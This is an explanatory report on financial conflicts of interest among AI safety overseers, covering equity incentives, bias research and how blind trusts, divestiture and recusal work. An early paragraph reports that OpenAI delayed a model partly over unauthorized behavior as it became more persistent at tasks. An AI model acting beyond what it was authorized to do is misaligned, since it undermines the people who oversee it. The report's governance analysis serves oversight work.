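# Blind Trusts, Divestiture and Recusal for AI Safety Overseers

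## Who oversees AI safety, and how can money conflict with the job?

An AI safety overseer is anyone with a formal part in judging or limiting the risks of an AI company's models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some overseers are directors of the company, while others work for a government or for an outside organization that tests models. Any of them may have a financial conflict of interest, which means they have a duty to judge impartially but stand to gain or lose money from their judgment. The clearest case is an overseer who owns shares in the company that wants to release the model. Since well before AI, governments and companies have handled such conflicts by having the person place the assets in a blind trust, sell them, or stay out of the decision.

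AI companies sometimes hold a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Two months later Anthropic, the maker of Claude, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how far a system's behavior fits human values and intent. The companies announced both delays themselves, but an overseer matters more when executives want to go ahead.

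### Four kinds of overseer

Company directors are the overseers closest to release decisions. A board chooses and supervises the chief executive, and some directors may also have a specific power over releases. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-person committee at OpenAI that can halt a release it finds unsafe.

Trustees work through appointments. At Anthropic, a body named the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that the company filed before it sold shares to the public. The directors then make the decisions about models. (The trustee who runs a blind trust does a different job, which is to manage somebody else's money.)

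Government officials can test models, write rules for the companies, and advise the politicians who hold stronger powers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by third parties they license. If adopted, this proposal could give officials more to do.

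Outside evaluators are organizations separate from the developer that test its models or audit its safety practices. They can influence a release by what they find and whom they tell, but the company normally decides how to respond. Under Amodei's proposals, some would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with roughly the access of an employee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects Anthropic to take embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do.

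### How a release decision turns into money

Equity means shares, options or other rights whose value rises and falls with the company's. Anthropic explained in a 2023 post about its trust that companies often pay directors in shares, which helps align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders. Most businesses want that alignment, but it creates a conflict of interest for a director whose task is to say when a product is too dangerous to sell.

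The strength of the financial incentive depends on the form of the equity. If a share falls from $100 to $90, its holder loses 10 percent. An option, which is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, can lose much more. If the fixed price is $75, using the option yields $25 when the share trades at $100 and $15 when it trades at $90, a drop of 40 percent.

Vesting creates a second conflict of interest. Companies usually grant equity on a schedule, and each portion vests, or becomes the holder's own, only if the holder is still in the post on a set date. An overseer can therefore lose every unvested share by voting in a way that displeases the people who can remove them, in addition to losing money if the share price falls. Holders normally cannot sell unvested shares.

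One release can affect the value of a whole company because a share price reflects what buyers expect the company to earn. A delay postpones sales and gives rivals time to win customers. It may also make investors suspect an undisclosed problem. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

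A hypothetical case puts a number on the conflict. An overseer holds $2 million of a lab's shares, a lab being a company that develops advanced models. The lab wants to release a new model now. The overseer thinks that it needs three more months of safety work, and expects a three-month delay to cut the share price by 10 percent. Ten percent of $2 million is $200,000, so voting for delay costs her $200,000. (This assumes that her vote settles the matter and that the price does not recover before she sells. If her vote has only a one-in-four chance of being decisive, its expected cost is $50,000.)

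Owning shares can also give an overseer a financial reason to favor delay over release. When Anthropic announced its training delay on November 30, 2026, its shares rose by roughly 7 percent at the opening of the market, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The overseer with $2 million of shares would have gained about $140,000. One morning of trading is weak evidence, though, and the stock had been on the market for less than two weeks. Amodei's announcement also contained a long program for regulation, so investors may have been reacting to more than the delay. And Anthropic had delayed training a future model rather than withholding a finished one that customers were waiting to buy.

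A shareholder also has reason to fear a disaster. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Equity makes an overseer a little more careful, but she can lose no more than the $2 million her shares are worth, however many other people the accident hurts. Suppose that immediate release carries some chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless, and that the three months of work would remove that risk. If the chance is 1 percent, immediate release costs her $20,000 in expectation, while the delay costs her $200,000. The two costs are equal when the chance is 10 percent, so an overseer who considered only her portfolio would prefer immediate release at any lower risk.

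### Stake, knowledge and power

A financial conflict arises when an overseer has a stake in a decision, knows about the stake, and has power over the decision. Without a stake, she has nothing to gain. A stake she does not know about cannot sway her, and if she has no say in the decision, she cannot act on her interest. Removing any one of these conditions is therefore enough, at least in principle, to prevent the conflict.

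US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on certain matters that affect their own finances. Under the rule, as given in the Office of Government Ethics' *Disqualifying financial interests* (2011), an official may not participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if, "to his knowledge," he has a financial interest in it and the matter will have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. A particular matter is one focused on specific parties or on a distinct class, such as one industry, so the rule does not cover broader policy.

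The statute defines power broadly. Its text, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, lists recommendation, advice and investigation alongside decision and approval, so an official who only writes the test report on a model may be participating as much as the one who acts on it. The stake is also broad, and *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, a guidance page on the federal rules, explains that the interests of a spouse or a prospective employer count as the official's own. These rules don't bind a company's directors, its trustees or a private evaluator, but the three elements are still a usable test for them and make it fairly easy to see what blind trusts, divestiture and recusal can each do.

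Divestiture means selling or giving up an asset to end a conflict of interest. Under the federal rules, an agency can direct an employee to sell when the conflict involves work that is central to the job or that colleagues cannot readily take over.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's assets without telling her what the trust holds. This is meant to prevent conflicts of interest by keeping the owner from knowing what she owns, but she still remembers what she put in. *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* therefore treats the original assets as a continuing conflict until the trustee has sold them or reduced them to less than $1,000. Only assets that the trustee buys later and keeps secret are free of the conflict.

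Recusal means taking no part in a decision because of a conflict of interest. A recused overseer keeps their shares.

Disclosure means telling an authority, or the public, what one owns. It removes none of the three elements, though it often comes before a device that does. Senior US officials file financial reports, which an ethics official in their agency reviews. If the reviewer finds a conflict, the reviewer and the filer can negotiate a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* lists recusal, divestiture, a trust, a waiver and resignation among the remedies.

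A waiver is official permission to take part in a decision despite a conflict, and it too lets the person keep all their holdings. Agencies generally consider one only when recusal and divestiture are both unreasonable and no exemption, such as the one for small shareholdings, applies. Granting a waiver amounts to a judgment that the government's need for the person's work outweighs the risk from the conflict.

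Applied to the overseer with $2 million of shares, the devices come out as follows.

| Device | Stake | Knowledge | Power | Her position when the vote comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Stays | Stays | Stays | She votes with $200,000 at risk, and others know it |
| Waiver | Stays | Stays | Stays | She votes with $200,000 at risk, with permission |
| Recusal | Stays | Stays | Goes | A delay would still cost her $200,000, but other people decide |
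| Blind trust | Stays until the trustee sells | Fades as the trustee sells | Stays | At first nothing has changed; later she cannot tell what a delay would cost her |
| Divestiture | Goes | Nothing left to know | Stays | She votes with nothing at risk |

The table covers only the shares. An overseer may also hope for a job at the lab or work for an organization that depends on the lab's fees, and selling shares removes neither stake. Friendships, reputations and convictions about AI can also bias judgment without any money changing hands. Federal conflict-of-interest law focuses on financial interests and leaves out most of these others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*.

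### Actual bias and the appearance of bias

The $200,000 can cause two harms. One is actual bias, in which the overseer votes for release when she would have voted for delay without the shares. The other is the appearance of bias, in which she votes exactly as she would have anyway, but people who learn of the shares may reasonably doubt it. This appearance can do damage on its own, since part of an overseer's use is that others can rely on her verdict.

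A device would neutralize actual bias only if it made the overseer decide as she would with no money at stake. Nobody can observe that directly. If she votes for release, perhaps the model was safe. Her own assurance does not help much either, because a stake can affect judgment "even subtly or unconsciously," as the Congressional Research Service puts it, and an honest person may not notice. The bias could even run the other way, if she votes for a needless delay to show that the shares do not control her. Easy decisions don't show whether she is biased. For example, a delay that raises the share price by 7 percent does not test anyone's independence from that price. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made this point about Anthropic's public commitments in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying that the real test comes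 when public benefit is costly.

Divestiture, a blind trust or recusal can remove the appearance of bias only if outsiders can confirm that the stake is gone, that the overseer cannot know of it, or that she took no part in the decision. This matters more when the decisions themselves are secret. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, declined to tell O'Brien whether the panel had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. People who cannot examine an overseer's reasoning have to rely on what they can learn about the overseer, and her finances are among the easier things to verify.

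A device can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. If the overseer sells her $2 million of shares and tells no one, the shares no longer give her a reason to favor release, but anyone who remembers that she owned them will still doubt her. If she instead announces that she has put them in a blind trust, and the trustee has not sold them, the doubts may fade even though she still knows that a delay would cost her $200,000.

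## Does a financial stake change people's judgment?

Nobody can observe how an overseer would have voted without her shares, so psychologists randomly assign people to one side of a dispute and compare the two sides' judgments. These experiments can show cause and effect, but they use small sums and invented situations. Other researchers compare the votes of many real decision-makers with and without a stake. Those studies cover decisions that mattered, but people who hold stakes may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

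### Reading the same evidence from two sides

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments on legal disputes. They randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant and had them read extensive material on the same case. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between the two sides' views must have come from the role itself. In a review of this work, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reported that people's judgments of what was fair favored their own side, and that this bias made negotiations break down. They attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information and found that debiasing the bargainers reduced the breakdowns.

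Unlike a litigant, an overseer is supposed to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who have acted for one side can give an impartial answer when asked. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. Everyone read the same packet about a company, E-Settle, which the buyer and seller then bargained over. The agents advised their clients. Each agent also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that figure.

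The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents gained nothing by favoring their client in the private report, and could lose their bonus for it. They knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents guessed that it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors'. In a second experiment with another 112 people, 57 percent of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent of the valuations were that close.

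The part about money is more surprising. Moore and colleagues gave some agents a flat $9, paid others more as the price moved in their client's favor, and let a third group win future business from the client. The private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups. Agents on the flat fee leaned too, so having acted for someone was enough. This is weak evidence that the size of a stake is irrelevant, because the 56 agents were spread over six conditions, or about nine in each, and only a few dollars separated the pay schemes. It does show that bias can arise without a financial stake. (The agents may also have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given in public. The researchers concede this, but think that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly.)

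Professional training did not remove the effect. In another experiment, the same researchers gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Half read that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The auditors had reason to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. The cases were hypothetical, and nobody's pay depended on the answers.

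### Why rules against corruption can miss this bias

A criminal penalty deters someone who knows she is about to do wrong and weighs the risk of getting caught. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised the penalties for accounting fraud in the United States. Moore and his coauthors argue that such penalties do little about a bias the person has not noticed. An overseer who has sincerely persuaded herself that a model is safe has no corrupt plan to give up. The penalty is also distant and unlikely, while the pressure from a client or colleague who wants a yes is immediate.

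Codes of conduct that tell professionals not to let money influence them have a weakness, because people are poor at noticing that influence in themselves, though they readily suspect it in others. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) describes a survey of radiation oncologists in which 5 percent thought gifts might affect them and a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. In another study, of doctors who attended two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs, 85 percent said that accepting the invitation would not influence their use of the drugs. The doctors' prescriptions for those drugs then nearly tripled. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this unnoticed influence "moral seduction."

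The federal conflict-of-interest statute applies whether or not an official can tell that her financial stake swayed her, since a prosecutor does not have to show that it did. Divestiture, a blind trust and recusal don't depend on her recognizing her own bias either. Disclosure does, at least in part, because she still has to correct for the stake when she votes.

### Votes on drugs at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether particular drugs are safe and useful enough to approve. These committees are among the closest parallels to an AI safety committee that anyone has studied at length. Some of the experts have financial ties to the company seeking approval, known as the sponsor, or to its competitors.

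In the larger of two main studies, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analyzed 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter found that, compared with members who had no ties, those with ties only to the sponsor had about one and a half times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members without ties. According to The Incidental Economist, the average member had a 52 percent chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63 percent for a member with ties only to the sponsor and 84 percent for one who advised only the sponsor.

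These gaps need not mean that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug, which is a selection effect. Or doctors who have worked with the drug may know more about its benefits than the rest of the committee. But expertise alone does not explain well why only exclusive ties went with more favorable votes, since someone who works with several companies in a field presumably knows at least as much as someone who works with one. Selection explains this better, because a doctor who admires one company's product is a natural recruit for that company and perhaps not for its rivals.

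Only a quarter of the financial interests in these data were ownership interests, so most of the evidence concerns fees and positions rather than shares. Kanter has since suggested that shares are among the strongest ties. According to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, she said that support rose from 50 to 85 percent among members who advised the sponsor or had "some kind of financial or ownership stake." Her spoken summary combines the two kinds of tie, so it cannot show the effect of shares alone.

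In an earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined whether conflicted members change what a committee decides. They reviewed transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004, 76 of which had a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, and recounted those votes without the members who had disclosed a conflict. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8, but no result changed.

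The 31 meetings are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the votes were unanimous. When a committee backs a drug unanimously, removing any three members cuts the margin by three, whatever their finances. A better test compares members within the same meeting. On that test, members with any conflict were about 10 percent more likely to support the drug than colleagues without one. But the effect came from members with ties to competitors, who were 20 percent more likely to support the drug, although their financial interest would normally be in opposing it. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a generally friendly attitude to the industry. They found no significant effect for ties to the sponsor, though they could use only 11 meetings for that comparison.

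The two studies' findings are compatible. On average, 13 percent of the participants in Pham-Kanter's data had an interest in the sponsor, which is one or two people on a committee of 13. If each of them is 11 points more likely to vote yes, the expected shift is about a fifth of a vote, which will rarely change a result. Conflicts can change a result when many members of the same committee have them. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was not in the Lurie team's sample, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, while the other members cast 56 percent of theirs for them. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. One biased vote would matter far more on a committee as small as OpenAI's than on a typical FDA panel.

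Later research has not settled the matter. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence linking committee members' financial ties to their votes mixed. The link was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favorably. Selection is an obvious explanation here too, because companies sometimes pay for sympathetic speakers to attend.

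### Legislators who own the shares

Studies of legislators are closer to the case of an overseer who holds equity, because legislators' financial stakes are usually in stock and their votes can move its price. *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (Peterson and Grose, 2020) compares more than 100,000 assets disclosed by members of the US House of Representatives with five votes on financial regulation and rescue between 1999 and 2008. It controls for party, ideology, wealth, campaign contributions and conditions in the member's district.

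The main comparison is between a member who owned no stock in the affected companies and a member whose holding was one standard deviation above the average. The shareholder was 8 percentage points more likely to vote for the 2008 rescue of the car makers, and 5 points more likely to support the bank rescue in each of two votes that autumn. The difference was 1.1 points for a 1999 law that allowed a large bank and an insurer to complete their merger. Bank shares made no significant difference in the fifth vote, which loosened the rules for financial derivatives. Of the five estimates, only the one for the car makers' rescue is statistically strong, at more than twice its standard error.

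Peterson and Grose describe their findings as associations because legislators' shares aren't randomly assigned. A member who believes that banks hold up the economy may buy bank stock and vote to rescue banks for the same reason. If a member buys stock shortly before a vote, the vote may even explain the purchase. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, found that stock purchases by congressional leaders are associated with their party's support for bills that help the companies. A leader who knows which bills are coming could simply be buying stock in the companies they will help.

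The political scientist Caleb Ziolkowski controlled for some of the differences between legislators by comparing senators from the same state and party on the same vote. In Good Authority, he described 5,696 such comparisons on trade and immigration from 2004 to 2014. When the two senators split, the one with more money in companies that stood to gain almost always voted for the measure. The association weakened as elections approached and was unusually strong among legislators who had announced their retirement. It was also nearly twice as strong for trade as for immigration, which gets more public attention. The paired senators may still have held different beliefs about trade, but that alone would not obviously explain why the association weakened near elections.

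Voting this way is legal, and a ban on trading would not necessarily stop it. In July 2026 the House passed a bill against stock purchases by members of Congress, but according to Axios' *House Democrats rage over GOP stock trading "set-up"* (2026), it lets them keep the stocks they already have. Peterson and Grose measured existing holdings like these.

### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is meant to help people discount an adviser's advice by the right amount, but in experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally discount it too little. They also found that disclosure can make the advice more biased. After disclosing a stake, advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate,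 which the researchers call moral licensing, and they may exaggerate further to offset the discount they expect.

A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an evaluator who does paid work for a lab thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of failing badly. If she doesn't disclose the contract, she lowers her estimate to 8 percent in her report, and readers believe it. If she does disclose it, she expects readers to adjust upward, so she reports 5 percent. Readers adjust only to 6 percent, which is further from her real view than the 8 percent they would have believed without the disclosure.

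Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy later found a similar problem in an experimental market, where agents told clients about the value of jars of coins while having a reason to promote one jar. Mandatory disclosure could make matters worse even though the agents had reputations to protect, and it may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients.

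However, some experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms offset the harm, according to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Cain and Banker are not persuaded, because they think disclosure works best in laboratory set-ups that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain helped run the original experiments and so is not neutral, but the objection is fair, because in real life readers usually can't tell whether a disclosed stake had any effect.

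In January 2002, the FDA began requiring committee members to disclose the type and dollar range of their conflicts at meetings on specific products. Lurie's team found that the disclosures became much more detailed, but the rates of conflict and recusal barely changed. Only 1 percent of members' appearances at meetings ended in recusal over the whole study period.

These results are evidence against relying on disclosure alone. They are much less relevant to the financial reports that senior US officials file, because an ethics official reads those reports and can seek a sale or a recusal, whereas the adviser's client in an experiment can only guess how much to discount the advice.

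### How far the findings carry to larger stakes

Most of this evidence involves stakes much smaller than the overseer's $2 million of shares. In the laboratory, the stakes were a few dollars. During the period that Lurie's team studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15 percent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Her holding is twenty times that dollar limit. Among the investments that members and voting consultants disclosed with a value, 30 percent were above $25,000.

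The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Many Politicians Voting for the TARP Bailout Protected Their Own Wealth* puts House members' investments in the financial sector at between $23.3 million and $74.5 million in total. About 30 percent of members owned such shares, so the average was very roughly $180,000 to $570,000 per owner. In that analysis, members whose portfolios were exposed to the stricken institutions were almost 60 percent more likely to vote for the 2008 bank rescue, a much larger difference than the 5 points that Peterson and Grose found on the same legislation. Because two careful analyses of the same bill differ so much, there is no sound way to extrapolate from them to stakes worth millions of dollars.

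A bigger stake gives a stronger motive, so $2 million probably matters at least as much as $25,000, but the effect need not grow in proportion. Once a stake has changed an overseer's vote on release, a larger one can't change it further, and strong evidence of danger would limit her ability to justify a yes vote to herself. Large holdings are also harder for the owner and others to overlook. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may notice the influence of money more easily than that of loyalty.

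Two features of AI oversight probably make the problem worse. First, the auditors in the experiment leaned toward their employer on cases the researchers had chosen because the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and whether an AI model is safe enough to release is often at least as open to interpretation. Second, the senators Ziolkowski studied followed their portfolios most closely when voters were least likely to hold them to account. A safety committee that deliberates in confidence may never have to explain a vote to the public.

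## How does a blind trust work, and when does it fail?

People are bad at noticing when money sways them, so an overseer who promises to ignore her shares may be unable to keep her promise. A blind trust is meant to make the promise unnecessary by hiding her holdings from her, but on the first day she still knows exactly what she put into it.

The most detailed rules for dealing with this are those for the executive branch of the US government. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 created the "qualified" blind trust, meaning one that the Office of Government Ethics has certified. The working rules are in part 2634 of the federal regulations, published in the eCFR's *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018). (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations.)

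### Setting up a qualified trust

An official who wants a blind trust must first consult the Office of Government Ethics, the only body that can certify one, according to its page *Qualified Trusts*. She then interviews banks and investment advisers. She may tell them that she prefers income to growth, for example, but she may not name an industry or set a split between stocks and bonds.

The trustee must be a financial institution that has never had a business affiliation with the official and employs none of her relatives. No single person may own more than 10 percent of it. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 would also let an individual lawyer, accountant or broker serve, but the Office of Government Ethics, citing its experience, refuses individuals except in unusual cases.

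Her lawyer drafts the trust from a model document and attaches a list of every asset she is putting in. The office certifies the draft, she and the trustee sign it, and she transfers the assets. From then on the trustee alone decides what to sell, when to sell it and what to buy with the proceeds.

After that, the official and the trustee may not speak about the trust, and the office screens every written message in advance. The official may write about only four things: cash she needs, her general financial aims, an asset that a new rule forbids her to hold, and an original asset she wants sold because it conflicts with duties she has since taken on. The trustee reports the trust's total value every quarter and its income every year, without naming any holding. The official may not see the trust's tax return and must take reasonable steps to avoid learning about the holdings in other ways.

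The one exception to this secrecy is that the trustee must promptly tell her when an original asset is completely gone or has fallen below the $1,000 limit, because the criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to the asset until she gets that notice.

Only executive branch officials, their spouses and their dependent children can use this system. A lab's director or an outside evaluator could copy the rules into a private contract, but no government office would vet the trustee or read the letters, so the director or evaluator could call almost any arrangement a blind trust.

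### A trust that holds one known asset

Suppose the overseer with $2 million of a lab's shares puts them all, 20,000 shares worth $100 each, into a qualified blind trust. The next morning she knows that the trust holds those shares and nothing else, and that voting for delay would still cost her $200,000. The Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials* says that such a trust is blind because the official will "eventually" lose sight of her holdings, as the trustee sells the old assets and buys new ones.

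Suppose the trustee sells 2,500 shares a quarter and the price holds steady. After a year 10,000 shares are left, and a delay would cost her $100,000. The trustee doesn't notify her of partial sales, so she can infer only that some shares remain. After two years the trustee sells the last shares and notifies her, and the conflict is over.

The overseer can use the quarterly statements to estimate roughly how much of her original stake is left. Suppose the trust is worth $2 million and the share price drops from $100 to $90 in one quarter. If the trustee has sold nothing, the trust's value falls to $1.8 million. If the trustee sold half the shares before the drop and bought assets whose prices held steady, it falls only to $1.9 million. She can look up the share price and work out which is more likely. Her estimate becomes less reliable as the trustee adds more assets whose prices move independently.

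The trustee might also never sell the original assets. The regulation leaves the trustee to decide when and how much to sell, and it sets no deadline. Most professional managers would not want a client's whole fortune in one stock. But the trustee works for the owner's financial benefit, so one who expects an AI lab's shares to triple has reason to keep many of them.

### Shares that the trustee cannot sell

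So far the example assumes that the trustee can find a market for the shares, but equity in AI labs often has none. Holders of shares in a private company commonly need its consent to transfer them and may have few chances to sell. After a company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up agreement usually stops insiders from selling for some months. Under federal rules, assets placed in a qualified trust must be free of restrictions on their sale unless the trust document describes the restriction and the head of the Office of Government Ethics approves it, but approval doesn't make the shares easier to sell. With a six-month lock-up and then a year of gradual sales, our overseer would wait 18 months for her notice, and a lab can release several models in that time.

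Unvested awards cause a longer delay. Suppose only half of her $2 million has vested, and the rest vests in four yearly portions of $250,000. She normally cannot transfer the unvested part, but she knows the schedule because she signed the award. Each year she receives another $250,000 of shares that she can identify, and if she puts them into the trust, the trustee has to start selling again. The trustee also cannot do anything about the unvested shares she would lose if the company removed her.

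### The diversified trust

The 1978 act created a second type of trust, the qualified diversified trust, which spreads the money so widely that knowing the contents hardly matters. When the trust begins, no single issuer other than the US government may account for more than 5 percent of its value, and no single economic or geographic sector for more than 20 percent. Every asset must be easy to sell and have regularly published daily prices. The Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (2012) explains that, with limits like these, an official's actions are unlikely to affect one company or sector enough to materially raise the value of the whole portfolio. The conflict-of-interest law therefore exempts even the original assets as soon as the trust begins.

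At the 5 percent limit, a 10 percent fall in one company's shares costs the overseer half a percent of her portfolio. If her trust were worth $2 million, she could hold $100,000 in any one company and would lose $10,000 in such a fall, compared with $200,000 if the whole trust were in that company. To hold $2 million in one company and stay within the limit, she would need a portfolio of $40 million.

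A federal AI official could not use a diversified trust to keep lab shares, because the initial portfolio cannot include companies with substantial activities in her main area of responsibility. The trust is useful to someone whose holdings are already diversified. Someone whose wealth is mostly in one lab would have to sell her shares before setting up the trust, and the sale itself would end the conflict over them.

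### Bill Frist and the letters from his trustees

The US Senate has its own version of the qualified blind trust, which the Senate Ethics Committee's *Qualified Blind Trusts Guide* calls the most comprehensive approach to financial conflicts of interest. Its best-known test was the case of Bill Frist, a Tennessee surgeon who became majority leader. Frist helped write national health legislation, and most of his wealth was in HCA, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, which his father and brother had helped found. He put the HCA shares into blind trusts in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frist Addresses Sale of Stock in Family’s Healthcare Company*, and moved them to new ones in 2000.

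In January 2003 Frist told a television interviewer that the trust was "totally blind" and that, as far as he knew, he owned no HCA stock. The Washington Post's *Letters Show Frist Notified Of Stocks in ‘Blind’ Trusts* later showed that the trustees had written to him and the Senate 15 times since 2001 about assets going into or out of his family's trusts. Two weeks before the interview, a trustee had told him that one trust had received between $15,000 and $50,000 of HCA shares. Earlier letters reported much larger additions, including one of $750,000 to $1.5 million in 2002.

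The trustees broke no rule by writing these letters, because the trust agreements required them to. The executive branch rules don't provide for notices of additions, so Frist would not have received the letters under those rules. But even without them, he had reason to think he still owned HCA shares. When the new trusts began in late 2000, the trustees disclosed that one of them held between $5 million and $25 million of HCA shares and that seven others held more than $1 million each. Nobody had told him since then that the trusts no longer held any.

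In 2005, with a run for president in mind, Frist decided to sell the HCA shares. Media Matters' *Media reports on Frist stock sale investigation largely omit company's history* (2005) recounts that he ordered the sale on June 13, and that the trustee sold Frist's own shares on July 1 and his wife's and children's a week later. On July 13, HCA warned of weak earnings. Its share price fell to $49.90, about 14 percent below the $58.22 it had reached on June 22, according to figures reported by Katz.

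The timing looked bad, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US attorney's office in Manhattan investigated for 18 months before closing the case in April 2007 without charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No charges as Frist stock inquiry ends* (2007) says their letters to Frist essentially cleared him. Frist had always said he used only public information, and CBS News' *Frist Won't Face Insider Trading Charges* quotes his statement that he had "acted properly."

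Investigators did not prove insider trading, though people sometimes remember it that way. The case does show that a blind trust can hold a well-known asset for a decade without becoming blind. The owner could also still order a sale. Senate rules allowed such an order only when new duties created a potential conflict, and Frist had taken on no new duties that year. An adviser told the Post that Frist had wanted to sell since his election as leader in 2002 and had only just learned that he could. The trustee chose the exact days, but Frist decided to sell, which gave investigators a reason to ask what he knew. They would not have had that reason if the trustee had sold the HCA shares in the 1990s.

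It is also unclear how much the trusts mattered to anyone in the Senate. The ethics committee cleared Frist in 1997 and 1999 to take part in health care debates despite his "substantial" HCA holdings, without considering whether they were in blind trusts. The trusts seem to have served mainly to answer critics.

### Mark Carney and the Brookfield options

Frist's trustees could have sold his shares at any time. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, has a stake that may be harder to sell, because it includes stock options he received as pay in a former job. He chaired the board of the investment company Brookfield Asset Management until January 2025. *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield Stock Options* (2026), by the Canadian civic project Parliament Audit, reports that he had 409,300 Brookfield options at the end of 2024, worth about US$6.8 million. As long as the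 share price stays above the price at which the options let him buy shares, each $1 rise would add about $409,000 to their value. One witness told a parliamentary committee that the options run until 2033.

Canadian law counts a blind trust as divestment, so a minister can either sell assets that government decisions might affect or place them in a trust. Carney chose the trust. Canada's ethics commissioner has a say in who the trustee is and knows what the trust contains. According to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026), the commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, told members of Parliament that Carney naturally knows what he put in, and that decisions about those companies could be profitable for him, though the trustee may have sold some of the assets since. Two witnesses said the commissioner had also acknowledged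 that the contents of such trusts don't change often.

Justin Beber, a senior Brookfield executive, testified that a rising share price benefits anyone who holds the company's options or deferred share units, including people who have left. Democracy Watch, a campaign group, argues in *More Key Information to Close Unethical Loopholes* (2026) that this testimony confirms the trust is not blind. The argument is convincing as long as the trustee keeps the options, because they are a claim on one named company, but outsiders cannot tell whether the trustee still has them.

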